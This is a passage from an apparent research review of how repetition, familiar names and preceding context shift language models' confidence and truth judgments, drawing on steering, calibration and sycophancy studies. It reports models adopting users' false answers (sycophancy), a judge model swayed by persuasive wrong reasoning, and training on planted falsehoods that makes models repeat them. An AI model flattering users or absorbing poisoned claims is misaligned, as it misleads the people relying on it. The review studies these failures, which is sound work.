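Tu and colleagues also changed "365 days" to "100 days" in the text placed before the reasoning. The change lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 18.4% to 13.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 61.0% to 58.8%. An obvious mistake gives a judge another reason to distrust the model, but it is also less predictable than the truth, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations either.

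Uninterrupted reasoning can be very persuasive. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both the answers and the reasoning, seeing the reasoning raised the share of answers GPT-4o passed from 52.8% to 91.6%, although only 46.4% were correct. Such reasoning often repeats the proposed answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B is asked when Toyota first came to the United States and mentions 1958 several times before giving it as the answer. The correct year is 1957. By then, "1958" is probably very easy for a judge to predict. But the reasoning also argues for 1958, so it is impossible to say how much the repetition contributed. A comparison text that mentioned the year equally often without arguing for it would help separate the two effects.

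### From predictability to judged truth

The grading studies differ from the spelling-list case in two ways. The texts were predictable mainly because of how the models had learned to write, not because the judges had just read them. The judges were also mostly rating quality or choosing the better answer, and a model could prefer predictable prose without believing predictable claims. Even proof that predictability affects grades would therefore not show whether repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to believe it.

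In the experiments on repetition, Xu et al. and Yan et al. measured probabilities but did not ask for truth ratings, while Bouleimen et al. collected truth ratings but did not report perplexities. We therefore don't know whether the claims that became most predictable were also the ones whose ratings rose most.

Indirect evidence suggests that making text more predictable to a model is not enough to raise its truth ratings. Repetition made text much more predictable to every OPT and LLaMA model that Yan and colleagues tested, including the smallest, and the effect grew with model size. Repetition very likely does the same in newer models, in which case the repeated tweets became more predictable to all four models in the Twitter experiment. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings barely rose, and GPT-5-nano's did not rise at all. Greater predictability could still be part of the reason that Gemma's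 and Qwen's ratings rose.

Xu and colleagues' remedy for loops could be used to test whether repetition raises truth ratings by making claims more predictable. They trained their model further on repeated sentences, penalizing it unless each copy was less probable than the one before. The model became much less repetitive without getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The same training could be applied to a model like Gemma, whose truth ratings rise with repetition. If the rise disappeared along with the gain in predictability, that would be good evidence that the gain causes the rise, provided the training had not changed how the model rates claims in general.

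## Context placed before a question and confidence in the answer

Text before a question can justifiably raise a model's confidence by helping it find the answer. An experiment has to measure accuracy as well as confidence to distinguish this from spillover. Fu and colleagues measured both on 1,460 trivia questions. They preceded each question with a few words or sentences that did not contain the right answer, and asked Qwen2.5-7B whether it could answer the question correctly.

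The researchers had added parameters to the model and trained them to predict whether its answers would be right, so it is fair to compare the judgment score (J, the normalized probability of "yes") with the share of questions the model got right. The last column shows the difference.

| Context before the question | Mean judgment score | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 | 0.19 |
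| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 | −0.24 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 | −0.14 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 | 0.17 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 | 0.38 |

### Related words and false sentences

Related words raised the judgment score by 7.5 points and accuracy by 7.0 points, so the gap between them barely changed. Presumably the words helped the model retrieve the answer. Correct related sentences raised accuracy more than confidence. Neither result shows spillover, because the model also answered more questions correctly.

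The averages don't rule out spillover. Related words might have raised confidence on some questions and accuracy on others, which would produce the same averages. In Reder and Ritter's experiments, people felt they knew the answers to arithmetic problems because the numbers were familiar. Familiarity could similarly have raised confidence on the questions where the related words didn't help.

Incorrect related sentences raised the confidence score by 17 points, more than any other context, while accuracy fell by one point. The overconfidence gap roughly doubled. One explanation is that the sentences mentioned things that also appeared in the question, and this familiarity raised the model's confidence in its answer.

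The other explanation is that the sentences acted as false evidence. Suppose the question asks for Buffalo Bill's surname and the sentence before it gives the name as Hickok. A model that believes the sentence has good reason to think it can answer. It is relying on a false premise, not mistaking familiarity for knowledge. Its extra confidence would not be spillover as defined here, because a plain assertion is evidence even when it is wrong.

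The comparison with correct sentences supports false evidence as the explanation. Both kinds of sentence were related to the question, so both should have made it seem familiar, yet the incorrect ones raised the score by 9.5 points more. This is probably because Fu and colleagues removed any context that contained a right answer, so the correct sentences could only give background, while the incorrect ones could still name a wrong answer. If many of them did, the model could take an answer from the context only when the sentences were incorrect.

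The accuracy figures fit this explanation less well. In Fastowski and Kasneci's experiment, a single false statement more than halved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy, whereas here the incorrect sentences lowered accuracy by one point. Accuracy was 11 points lower than with correct sentences, so perhaps the incorrect ones misled the model on some questions and reminded it of the right answer on others. Or perhaps many of them were wrong about a side detail and suggested no answer, in which case familiarity could explain more of the effect. Counting how often the model repeated a wrong answer from the sentence would help decide between these possibilities.

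Kelley and Lindsay warned some of their volunteers that the list contained wrong answers, but Qwen2.5-7B received no such warning. Labeling the sentences as unreliable would bring the experiment much closer to the human one.

### When misleading text changes the answer

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied how a model's certainty changes when false context changes its answer. They had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but misleading passages for questions from two standard collections. They sampled 15 answers to each question, with and without the passage, and selected the questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong after reading the passage.

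Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B became more certain about these questions, even though the passage contradicted the answer they would otherwise have given. Fanar1-9b showed a weaker change in the same direction, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B stayed about as certain as before. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given a passage in which a fictional "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election. It then named him as president, and this answer had higher internal scores than its earlier answer, Joe Biden.

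The instructions make this result less surprising. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a passage, they told the model to answer only from its sources and to say it didn't know if the sources weren't enough. A model that followed these instructions should have given the passage's answer, and its confidence could reflect what the passage stated rather than whether it was true. The choice of questions also matters, because the researchers kept only those on which the model usually gave the passage's answer and left out many on which it switched between the two answers.

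There is a further difficulty with their main measure of uncertainty, which they computed for each token as

uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

where the aₖ are the model's raw scores for the K highest-scoring tokens. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it does change this measure. Ten scores that add up to 90 give an uncertainty of 0.10. If each score is 10 higher, they add up to 190 and the uncertainty falls to 0.05, although every token is exactly as probable as before. The greater certainty that the researchers report is therefore not necessarily a rise in token-probability confidence.

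Results from a test with conflicting passages are harder to explain as obedience to a single source. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two passages that supported a wrong one. The models' stated confidence was about the same in both cases, but expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by about a third on average when the false passages were present. The models should have become less confident when their sources disagreed. Their failure to do so shows poor weighing of evidence, which can be explained without a familiarity signal.

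### Consistent wrong answers

A model can be more confident in some wrong answers than in others even without added context. From a pool of 5,000 trivia questions, Fu and colleagues selected the 1,149 that their trained model got wrong in all 16 attempts. They grouped these questions by the model's consistency, measured as the share of attempts in which it gave its most common wrong answer.

| Consistency | Mean judgment score | Number of questions |
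|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.41 | 840 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.49 | 178 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.57 | 71 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.59 | 29 |
| 80% to 100% | 0.81 | 31 |

The judgment score rose steadily with consistency, although accuracy was zero in every row. Across individual questions, the rank correlation was a modest 0.24. The jump in the last row is based on only 31 questions. If the collection's official answers to some of these were wrong or out of date, the model's confidence may have been justified.

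Answers that a model gives consistently are usually more likely to be right, but not when the test includes only questions that the model always gets wrong.

No exposure preceded these answers, so this is not spillover. But it suggests another way the false sentences could have raised confidence. If reading "Hickok" makes more of a model's possible answers "Hickok", the model may base its confidence on that agreement rather than on familiarity with the question.

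### The same reasoning, rated more highly

A model's own reasoning is also context, and its confidence should depend on it. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to 440 math problems, then showed it progressively more of each solution before asking whether it could solve the problem. A problem it had solved had a 60% chance of getting a higher confidence score than one it had failed when the model saw only the question, and a 91% chance when it saw the full reasoning.

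In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) had Qwen3-32B work through 500 math problems under three conditions: with only the problem in the prompt, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and after an earlier exchange about a different problem. They removed the last 64 tokens from each piece of reasoning and had the model rate its confidence in the rest, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". They then kept the reasoning the same, changed the context before it, and had the model rate its confidence again. The table shows the percentage of solutions rated "almost certain".

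| Where the reasoning was written | Rated with no extra text | With 128 tokens of Shakespeare | With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no extra text | 62.0 | 68.0 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2 | 48.2 | 85.4 | 64.4 |
| After another problem | 46.8 | 55.5 | 86.7 | 70.5 |

In the second row, the model wrote its solutions with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt. It was almost certain about 85.4% of them when the Shakespeare was still there, but only 41.2% of the same solutions when it was removed.

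Shakespeare's plays are not evidence about algebra, and the prompt labeled them "Old data", so the extra confidence meets the definition of spillover. But familiarity is a poor explanation for it, because the plays had nothing to do with the problem or its answer. Evidently, a model's confidence can rise after it reads text that doesn't make what it is judging more familiar.

Average confidence also rose less than the share of top ratings. The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, which stood for probabilities of 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. If we take the middle of each range, the increase in the share of top ratings from 41.2% to 85.4% raises average confidence from about 89% to 94%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s for the same solutions rose from 82.1% to 90.2%, which raises average confidence by less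 than a tenth of a point.

Even so, the added text made the model more likely to stop reasoning sooner. When Rodionov and colleagues had it continue from nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text and 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also used words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" less than half as often. On a harder set of olympiad problems, a longer extract from Shakespeare reduced the accuracy of all five models tested. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and it did about half as much reasoning.

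The researchers did not record confidence on the olympiad problems, so it is unclear whether higher confidence caused the models to check less. Checking less could instead have raised their confidence, or the long prompt could have caused both. Mathematical lemmas had much the same effect as Shakespeare on reasoning length and accuracy in the two models tested, so the amount of extra text may matter more than its subject.

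### Phrases that go with confidence

The wording of a model's reasoning may also affect its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from seven models on multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. They then used one regression to find words and short phrases whose frequency predicted this probability, and another to find those that predicted a correct answer.

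The phrases linked to confidence had little overlap with those linked to accuracy. In a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "option" and "options hmm" went with higher confidence, and "perhaps" and "really stuck" with lower confidence, but hardly any of the phrases most strongly linked to confidence had a measurable link to accuracy. Repetitions such as "option option" and "step step" also predicted confidence in several models. This may be because repetition makes text more predictable, but such phrases could also be a by-product of a model getting stuck in a loop.

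Some of the words probably reflect the subject of the question. For the same model, "salary" and "energy" were among the words associated with higher confidence, and "pythagorean theorem" was associated with lower confidence. A model may be more confident about some subjects than others, without the words having any effect.

To test whether the phrases affect confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases that most strongly predicted high confidence. Expected calibration error fell in six of the seven models and did not change in the other. They also told the models to use the phrases, and concluded that this made the models more overconfident, but calibration error fell in five of the seven models in that test too.

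The results for Phi-4 mini contradict the paper's conclusion most clearly, because telling the model to use phrases that go with high confidence seems to have made it much less confident. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 66.0% and it was overconfident, so its average confidence was above 66%. With the instruction, its accuracy fell to 24.5% and its expected calibration error fell from 0.285 to 0.132. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so its average confidence was then at most about 38%.

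Instructions like these can change how a model reasons as well as which words it uses. Another test avoided this problem by lowering the scores of the phrases' tokens as the model wrote. Calibration error fell in several models, and accuracy mostly held steady. This is better evidence that wording has some effect on confidence, but it doesn't show that the phrases work by making anything seem familiar.

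### Why unrelated context points in different directions

The choice of control can change the apparent size of an effect, because unrelated text can itself change a model's confidence. In the trivia experiment, unrelated words reduced the judgment score from 0.60 to 0.18, even though accuracy rose slightly. Shakespeare text made Qwen3-32B more confident. Fu and colleagues report that the score was 49 points higher after related words than after unrelated ones, but about 85% of this difference came from the drop caused by the unrelated words. Compared with the bare question, related words added only 7.5 points, and accuracy rose by almost as much.

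Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the experimenters asked. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two questions. Models guessed a city from a series of hints, and the researchers then added an exchange with no new information, such as a question about whether this was a valid hint, answered "yes". They measured the probability the model gave to its guess being correct, and the probability it gave to the hints being enough to establish that guess as the only correct answer. The table shows how the empty exchange changed each probability, in percentage points.

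| Model | Guess is correct | Hints are sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +11.8 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0 | −11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.8 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +14.6 | −11.8 |

After the same empty exchange, Qwen2.5-72B gave a higher probability that a guess was correct and a lower score for whether the hints were sufficient. The models guessed again after the exchange, so some of these changes may reflect a new guess. The rise in the first column is also not general, since in a second game with yes-or-no clues, the probability that the guess was correct fell by about four points on average. The sufficiency score was more consistent, falling in seven of the eight comparisons across the two games.

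In the trivia experiment, the model had to judge whether it could answer a question before it gave an answer. It may have taken this partly as a question about whether the preceding text helped, and unrelated words clearly didn't. Rodionov's model instead rated a nearly complete solution, which the Shakespeare text did not undermine.

The rest of the context probably matters too. In the *NOVA* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant passages raised stated confidence when the model also had a passage containing the right answer. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents, added ten random documents to the ten the system had retrieved. Accuracy and certainty both fell for most systems on two of the three sets of tasks, but did not change on the third, where the underlying model already did well. Perhaps the random documents made useful information harder to find,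 in which case the models were right to become less certain.

The experiments also differed in the length and placement of the context. As little as 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share of "almost certain" ratings from 62% to 68%, and 16,000 tokens raised it to 90%. Fu's contexts were short. Tu and colleagues put the irrelevant facts that lowered trust right next to the reasoning, whereas the Shakespeare text came before the problem, under a label that marked it as old.

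The judgment score may have fallen partly because of the model's training. Fu and colleagues trained the added parameters mainly on questions with no text before them, so any preceding text was unusual, and unrelated words were perhaps the most unusual. They did not run the same test on the model before this training, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the training created the model's sensitivity to context or preserved it.

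No experiment has varied the question, the length of the text and its placement separately in the same model. Until one does, a difference in confidence between a long conversation and a fresh one is weak evidence of a familiarity effect. In the spelling-list example, the twenty messages in between could have added some of the 15 extra points for "Osorno is in Chile" even if Osorno had never been on the list.

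## Familiar names and claims repeated in training

A model can recognize a name that has not come up in the conversation, because the name was common in its training text. This is not spillover as defined here, since the training text usually also contained facts about the name, but it shows whether recognizing something can make a model act as if it had more information than it does. If a name that appeared thousands of times in training can't have this effect, a name that appeared once in a spelling list probably can't either.

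### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for an internal signal of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component got the score

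separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A component that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Some components scored highly for all four kinds of name, and others responded much more often to unknown names than to known ones across all four kinds. For example, one component responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another responded to the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

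Each component corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, so the researchers could strengthen it by adding that direction, a method called steering. When they added the "unknown" direction, the smaller Gemma model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model invented facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, when it had declined to answer without steering. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

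The added directions were about twice as large as the activations, so these results don't show what the signal does at its normal strength. Changing the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence. But the researchers sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them, so the signal might indicate available knowledge and not just a familiar name.

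### A familiar name and the wrong paper

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a case on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in which a model's recognition did not match its knowledge. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and declined to answer. They found a group of "can't answer" features, much like those in Gemma, that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers suppress them. According to Anthropic, Claude answers only when something inhibits its default reluctance to speculate.

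When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features for a question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain reply instead of "Basketball".

They also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several known-name features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan, and weakening them enough made the model refuse. Recognizing the name seems to have helped switch off the refusal, even though the model did not name a correct paper. People in Reder and Ritter's experiments made a similar mistake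 when familiar numbers led them to think they could retrieve an answer.

This is one example, and the researchers again had to change the features far beyond their normal levels. Strengthening the unknown-name features also failed to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the account is incomplete. Refusal is only a rough sign of low confidence, because a model can answer even when its confidence is low.

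### Recognition without reliable answers

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared recognition with accuracy in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. The questions asked who various athletes were, and included 42 famous ones. In every model, a probe gave a famous athlete a higher familiarity score than an invented one in about 99% of pairs or more. Accuracy varied far more:

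| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes answered correctly, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grading required five correct answers out of five and penalized answers cut short by a length limit, so it understates the models' knowledge. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements. Of the four models' 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged.

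Models can tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, so that test is too easy to show whether larger models recognize names better. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) instead used 1,200 real Polish people and places at ten levels of popularity, plus 240 invented ones. In models trained heavily on Polish text, familiarity scores rose with popularity, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlations were at most 0.11.

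After extra training on Polish text, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. This is good evidence that the signal depends on the text a model was trained on, and that it can vary by degree.

Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction that separated famous athletes from obscure and invented ones. Pushing toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing toward "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies for them. Steering equally hard in random directions mostly garbled the text, so the size of the change can't explain the result. However, the steering continued throughout each answer, so the experiment shows that this direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own recognition of a name normally does.

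Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each of four families. Only Gemma ever refused, so recognition had no visible effect on refusals in the other three. Gemma refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Whether a model acts on a familiarity signal seems to depend heavily on how its developers trained it to handle uncertainty.

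### Popular but wrong

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured confidence instead of refusals. They asked six models who directed a movie or performed a song, and asked three of them where a basketball player came from. They defined confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They estimated a name's popularity from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its association with the question from the number of articles that mention both.

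The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and confidence in wrong answers, after controlling for the other two measures. Each range runs from the model with the lowest correlation to the model with the highest.

| Questions | Popularity of the answer | Association between question and answer | Popularity of the question's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
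| Songs | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Basketball | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For movies and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared alongside the subject of the question. For example, a model might name a movie's producer instead of its director, which is similar to answering "Hickok" to the question about Buffalo Bill. This link was no weaker in Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters than in those with 7 billion. A well-known subject did little by itself to raise confidence, though the subject's fame was the best predictor for basketball.

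The basketball data in *Popular but Wrong* fit the title better than the movie data do. ChatGPT's wrong answers about basketball players had a median of 186 Wikipedia editions, compared with 75 for its right answers. For movies, the medians were 5 for wrong answers and 21 for right ones.

The correlations could also arise because the remaining tokens of a famous name are easy to predict once a model has written the first part. This raises the average probability even if the model was unsure which name to give. Association is also often useful evidence that an answer is correct. Correct answers usually had even stronger associations with the question than wrong ones, so Ni and colleagues could use popularity and association to lower average confidence in wrong answers from 77% to 25%.

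### Recall and truth

If an association produces both right and wrong answers, a model may have trouble telling them apart. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Llama 3 and Mistral models. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, they called it an associated error. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because Obama and Chicago often appear together. They called other wrong answers unassociated errors, such as a guess about the birthplace of someone the model doesn't recognize.

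Llama assigned a higher probability to a correct answer than to an unassociated error in 86% of pairs, but for associated errors it did so in only 49%, no better than chance. A probe on the model's activations did somewhat better, at 93% and 69%. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Some similarity between associated errors and correct answers is inevitable, because the study defines associated errors as those that depend on the name, as correct answers do. The probe's 69% also shows that the activations contain some information about truth.

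The researchers then trained Llama to refuse questions it had got wrong while keeping its correct answers. They did this with each kind of error separately and tested the results on new questions:

| Errors used in training | Refusals, unassociated errors | Refusals, associated errors | Refusals, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | – |

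After training on unassociated errors, the model refused questions that had led to associated errors about as often as it refused questions it had originally answered correctly. It had learned to refuse when it recalled little about the subject, which didn't help when it recalled something misleading.

Associated errors rose from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% about the most popular, while correct answers rose from 5% to 52%. Relying on familiarity therefore makes sense overall for these questions, much as it does for people in everyday life.

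### Falsehoods repeated in training

These studies compare names that already differed in familiarity. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, instead changed what models had read. They paired 52 well-known facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with plausible falsehoods, such as that they hit a ball. They wrote many versions in the style of news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia articles, then trained four Qwen2.5 models further on this text alone.

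| Share of the text that was false | Answers that matched the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the false text replaced correct answers with false ones rather than just making the models vaguer. The models' token probabilities shifted in the same way. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on false versions, the first token of the false answer was typically about 1,500 times as likely as that of the correct answer. With 10% false text, the correct answer's first token was still at least 20 times as likely as the false one's.

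Churina and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, but the comparison is loose. The training text asserted the falsehoods, which gave the models evidence for them, and this kind of training is meant to make a model learn from text. The researchers also varied the proportion of false text, not the number of repetitions, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of what most of the text said. Repeating the claims with a clear statement that they were false would be a better test.

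It is also unclear how far the models came to believe the falsehoods. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became less common, but more of the replies matched neither the true nor the false version, so some of what the models learned may have been tied to the English wording. With longer training, their explanations broke down into repetitive loops, a sign of wider damage.

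### From training to context

This evidence doesn't show that mentioning a name in a conversation has the same effect as training a model on it. A mention makes the name easier to predict the second time, but no one appears to have tested whether it also activates known-name features. A researcher could include the name Michael Batkin in a spelling exercise, then ask which sport he plays and check whether those features activate. If they don't, the mistake about Karpathy's paper is weak evidence about the effects of earlier context.

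Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, varied the context and found that familiar material had a smaller effect than unfamiliar material. They asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists contained claims from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others contained claims using newly invented names, such as that Norminsk is in Jamoates. The table shows the percentage of true statements that the median model first called true but no longer did after the list.

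| Statements in the list | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns from real statements | 51 | 49 |
| Invented, with letter patterns from fiction | 53 | 67 |
| Fiction | 27 | 34 |
| Fiction, only claims that are true in the story | 17 | 29 |

The difference was less clear for a third set of statements, about medicines. The invented names were less familiar by the researchers' measure. In the lists about cities, models gave invented key words an average probability of about 0.02, compared with about 0.17 for those from fiction.

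This result is hard to reconcile with a simple fluency account, in which text that is easier to process seems truer. On that account, familiar fiction should be more believable than invented claims, and so more likely to disturb a model's other beliefs, but the invented claims disturbed them more. The familiarity of the tested statements can't explain the difference, because the statements were the same in every condition. If the models had judged familiarity by comparison with the surrounding text, "Surat" should have seemed more familiar after a hundred invented names, and the models should have been more willing to call the statement true.

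The invented names may instead have made models less willing to call anything true. The same lists tended to cause fewer changes in the other direction, from "not true" to "true", which fits this explanation. Unrelated words likewise lowered the judgment score in Fu's trivia experiment. The list might also have led a model to treat the questions as being about an imaginary world. It could then reasonably answer "neither true nor false", which Dies and colleagues counted as withdrawing a belief.

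## User claims, repetition and sycophancy

In ordinary conversations, a claim often enters the context because the user believes it. If a user writes "I think Osorno is in Peru" and the model later agrees, the claim's familiarity may be the cause, but the model may also be treating the user's statement as evidence, or may have learned in training that people like agreement. Experiments on sycophancy vary who makes a false claim, how they phrase it and how often they repeat it. These experiments show fairly well how much the speaker matters, but it is harder to establish whether the claim's presence alone has any effect.

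### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept questions that a model answered correctly, used another model to find the most plausible wrong option, and added a sentence endorsing it. In one version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named the option. In others, the user attributed it to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources, or the model called a lookup tool that returned it.

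The models adopted wrong answers from every kind of source. They followed credible sources far more often than the user's opinion, and the user's opinion more often than a friend's. Tool results were especially influential, and for most models, a user's report of a tool result had nearly as much influence as the result itself.

The researchers also tried stating that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed it more often as the figure rose, which is what they should do. If a source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, Bayes' rule gives

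odds after = odds before × p(n − 1) / (1 − p)

where p is the source's accuracy and n is the number of options. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so the odds should rise 2.25-fold for a source with 20% accuracy and 81-fold for one with 90%. A model that gave the endorsed option a 2% chance should move to about 4% in the first case and 62% in the second. Adopting a wrong answer from a very reliable source can therefore be reasonable. But even 20% is twice the accuracy of random guessing, so this test had no condition in which the claim was present and carried no evidence.

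In another test, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed a different one, then swapped the options between the two speakers. When the models changed their answers, they favored the more trustworthy source's option, often by a large margin. Each speaker named one wrong option once, so familiarity can't explain the preference.

A user's unsupported opinion can still influence a model's answer far too much. In the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the log-odds of a wrong option by 5.6 on average, compared with 6.5 for a source described as reliable. By the formula above, a source that is right 90% of the time on a four-option question justifies a rise of only 3.3. The gap was larger in Qwen2.5-7B, where the rises were 16.4 for the user and 25.0 for the reliable source. I would not read much into the absolute sizes, since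 chat models' token probabilities are often extreme to begin with.

### Answers the user will never see

Models might agree with users because training rewarded answers that people liked. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false opinion shifted answers by about the same amount either way.

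The models could identify who would receive the answer, so they had not simply ignored the instructions. They also used this information in a side task where one choice earned points only if the user received the response.

This is good evidence against calculated flattery, in which a model gives the user one answer and would give a grader another. But if human feedback trained a model to agree with sentences that begin "I believe", the model might still do so out of habit when the person who holds the belief can't see the reply.

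All of these tests put the claim in the same message as the question. The researchers also let the model answer first, then had the user ask "Are you sure?" and endorse the wrong option. More credible and more accurate sources again had more influence. But adoption of the same wrong option on the same question had a correlation of only 0.49 between the two formats, so a model that rejects a wrong option in one format may adopt it in the other.

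Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist those from better sources. In this comparison, a model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Both models adopted the user's suggestion about four-fifths as often as the credible source's. Opus 5 adopted far fewer suggestions, but by this measure it was no better than Sonnet 5 at telling strong support from weak.

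### Bare assertions and claimed expertise

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and math diagrams. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and added one sentence asserting a wrong answer, either with the question or after the model had replied. The table shows the share of answers that changed to the wrong one, averaged over the models.

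| How the user put the wrong answer | With the question | After the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X" | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| As an expert | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| As the view of everyone consulted | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| "I believe the correct answer is X" | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| "I am absolutely convinced the answer is X" | 24.0% | 23.8% |

Islam and colleagues' figures suggest that the framing of the pressure matters, because the rates ranged from 24% to 58% even though every version contained the wrong answer. This counts against their conclusion that framing matters less than the mere presence of pressure. A more likely explanation is that "The answer is X" could be a line from an answer key, whereas "I believe" and "I am absolutely convinced" mark the claim as one person's view. Rates also varied among paraphrases of the bare assertion, from 47% for "It's X" to 68% for "The correct answer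 is X".

The lowest rates suggest that reading the wrong answer once had little effect by itself. After Grok 4.2 had replied, a user who claimed expertise changed only 1% of its answers, and one who expressed conviction changed under 2%. Familiarity could have had a larger effect only if those wordings also made the model more likely to reject the wrong answer, which would have hidden that effect.

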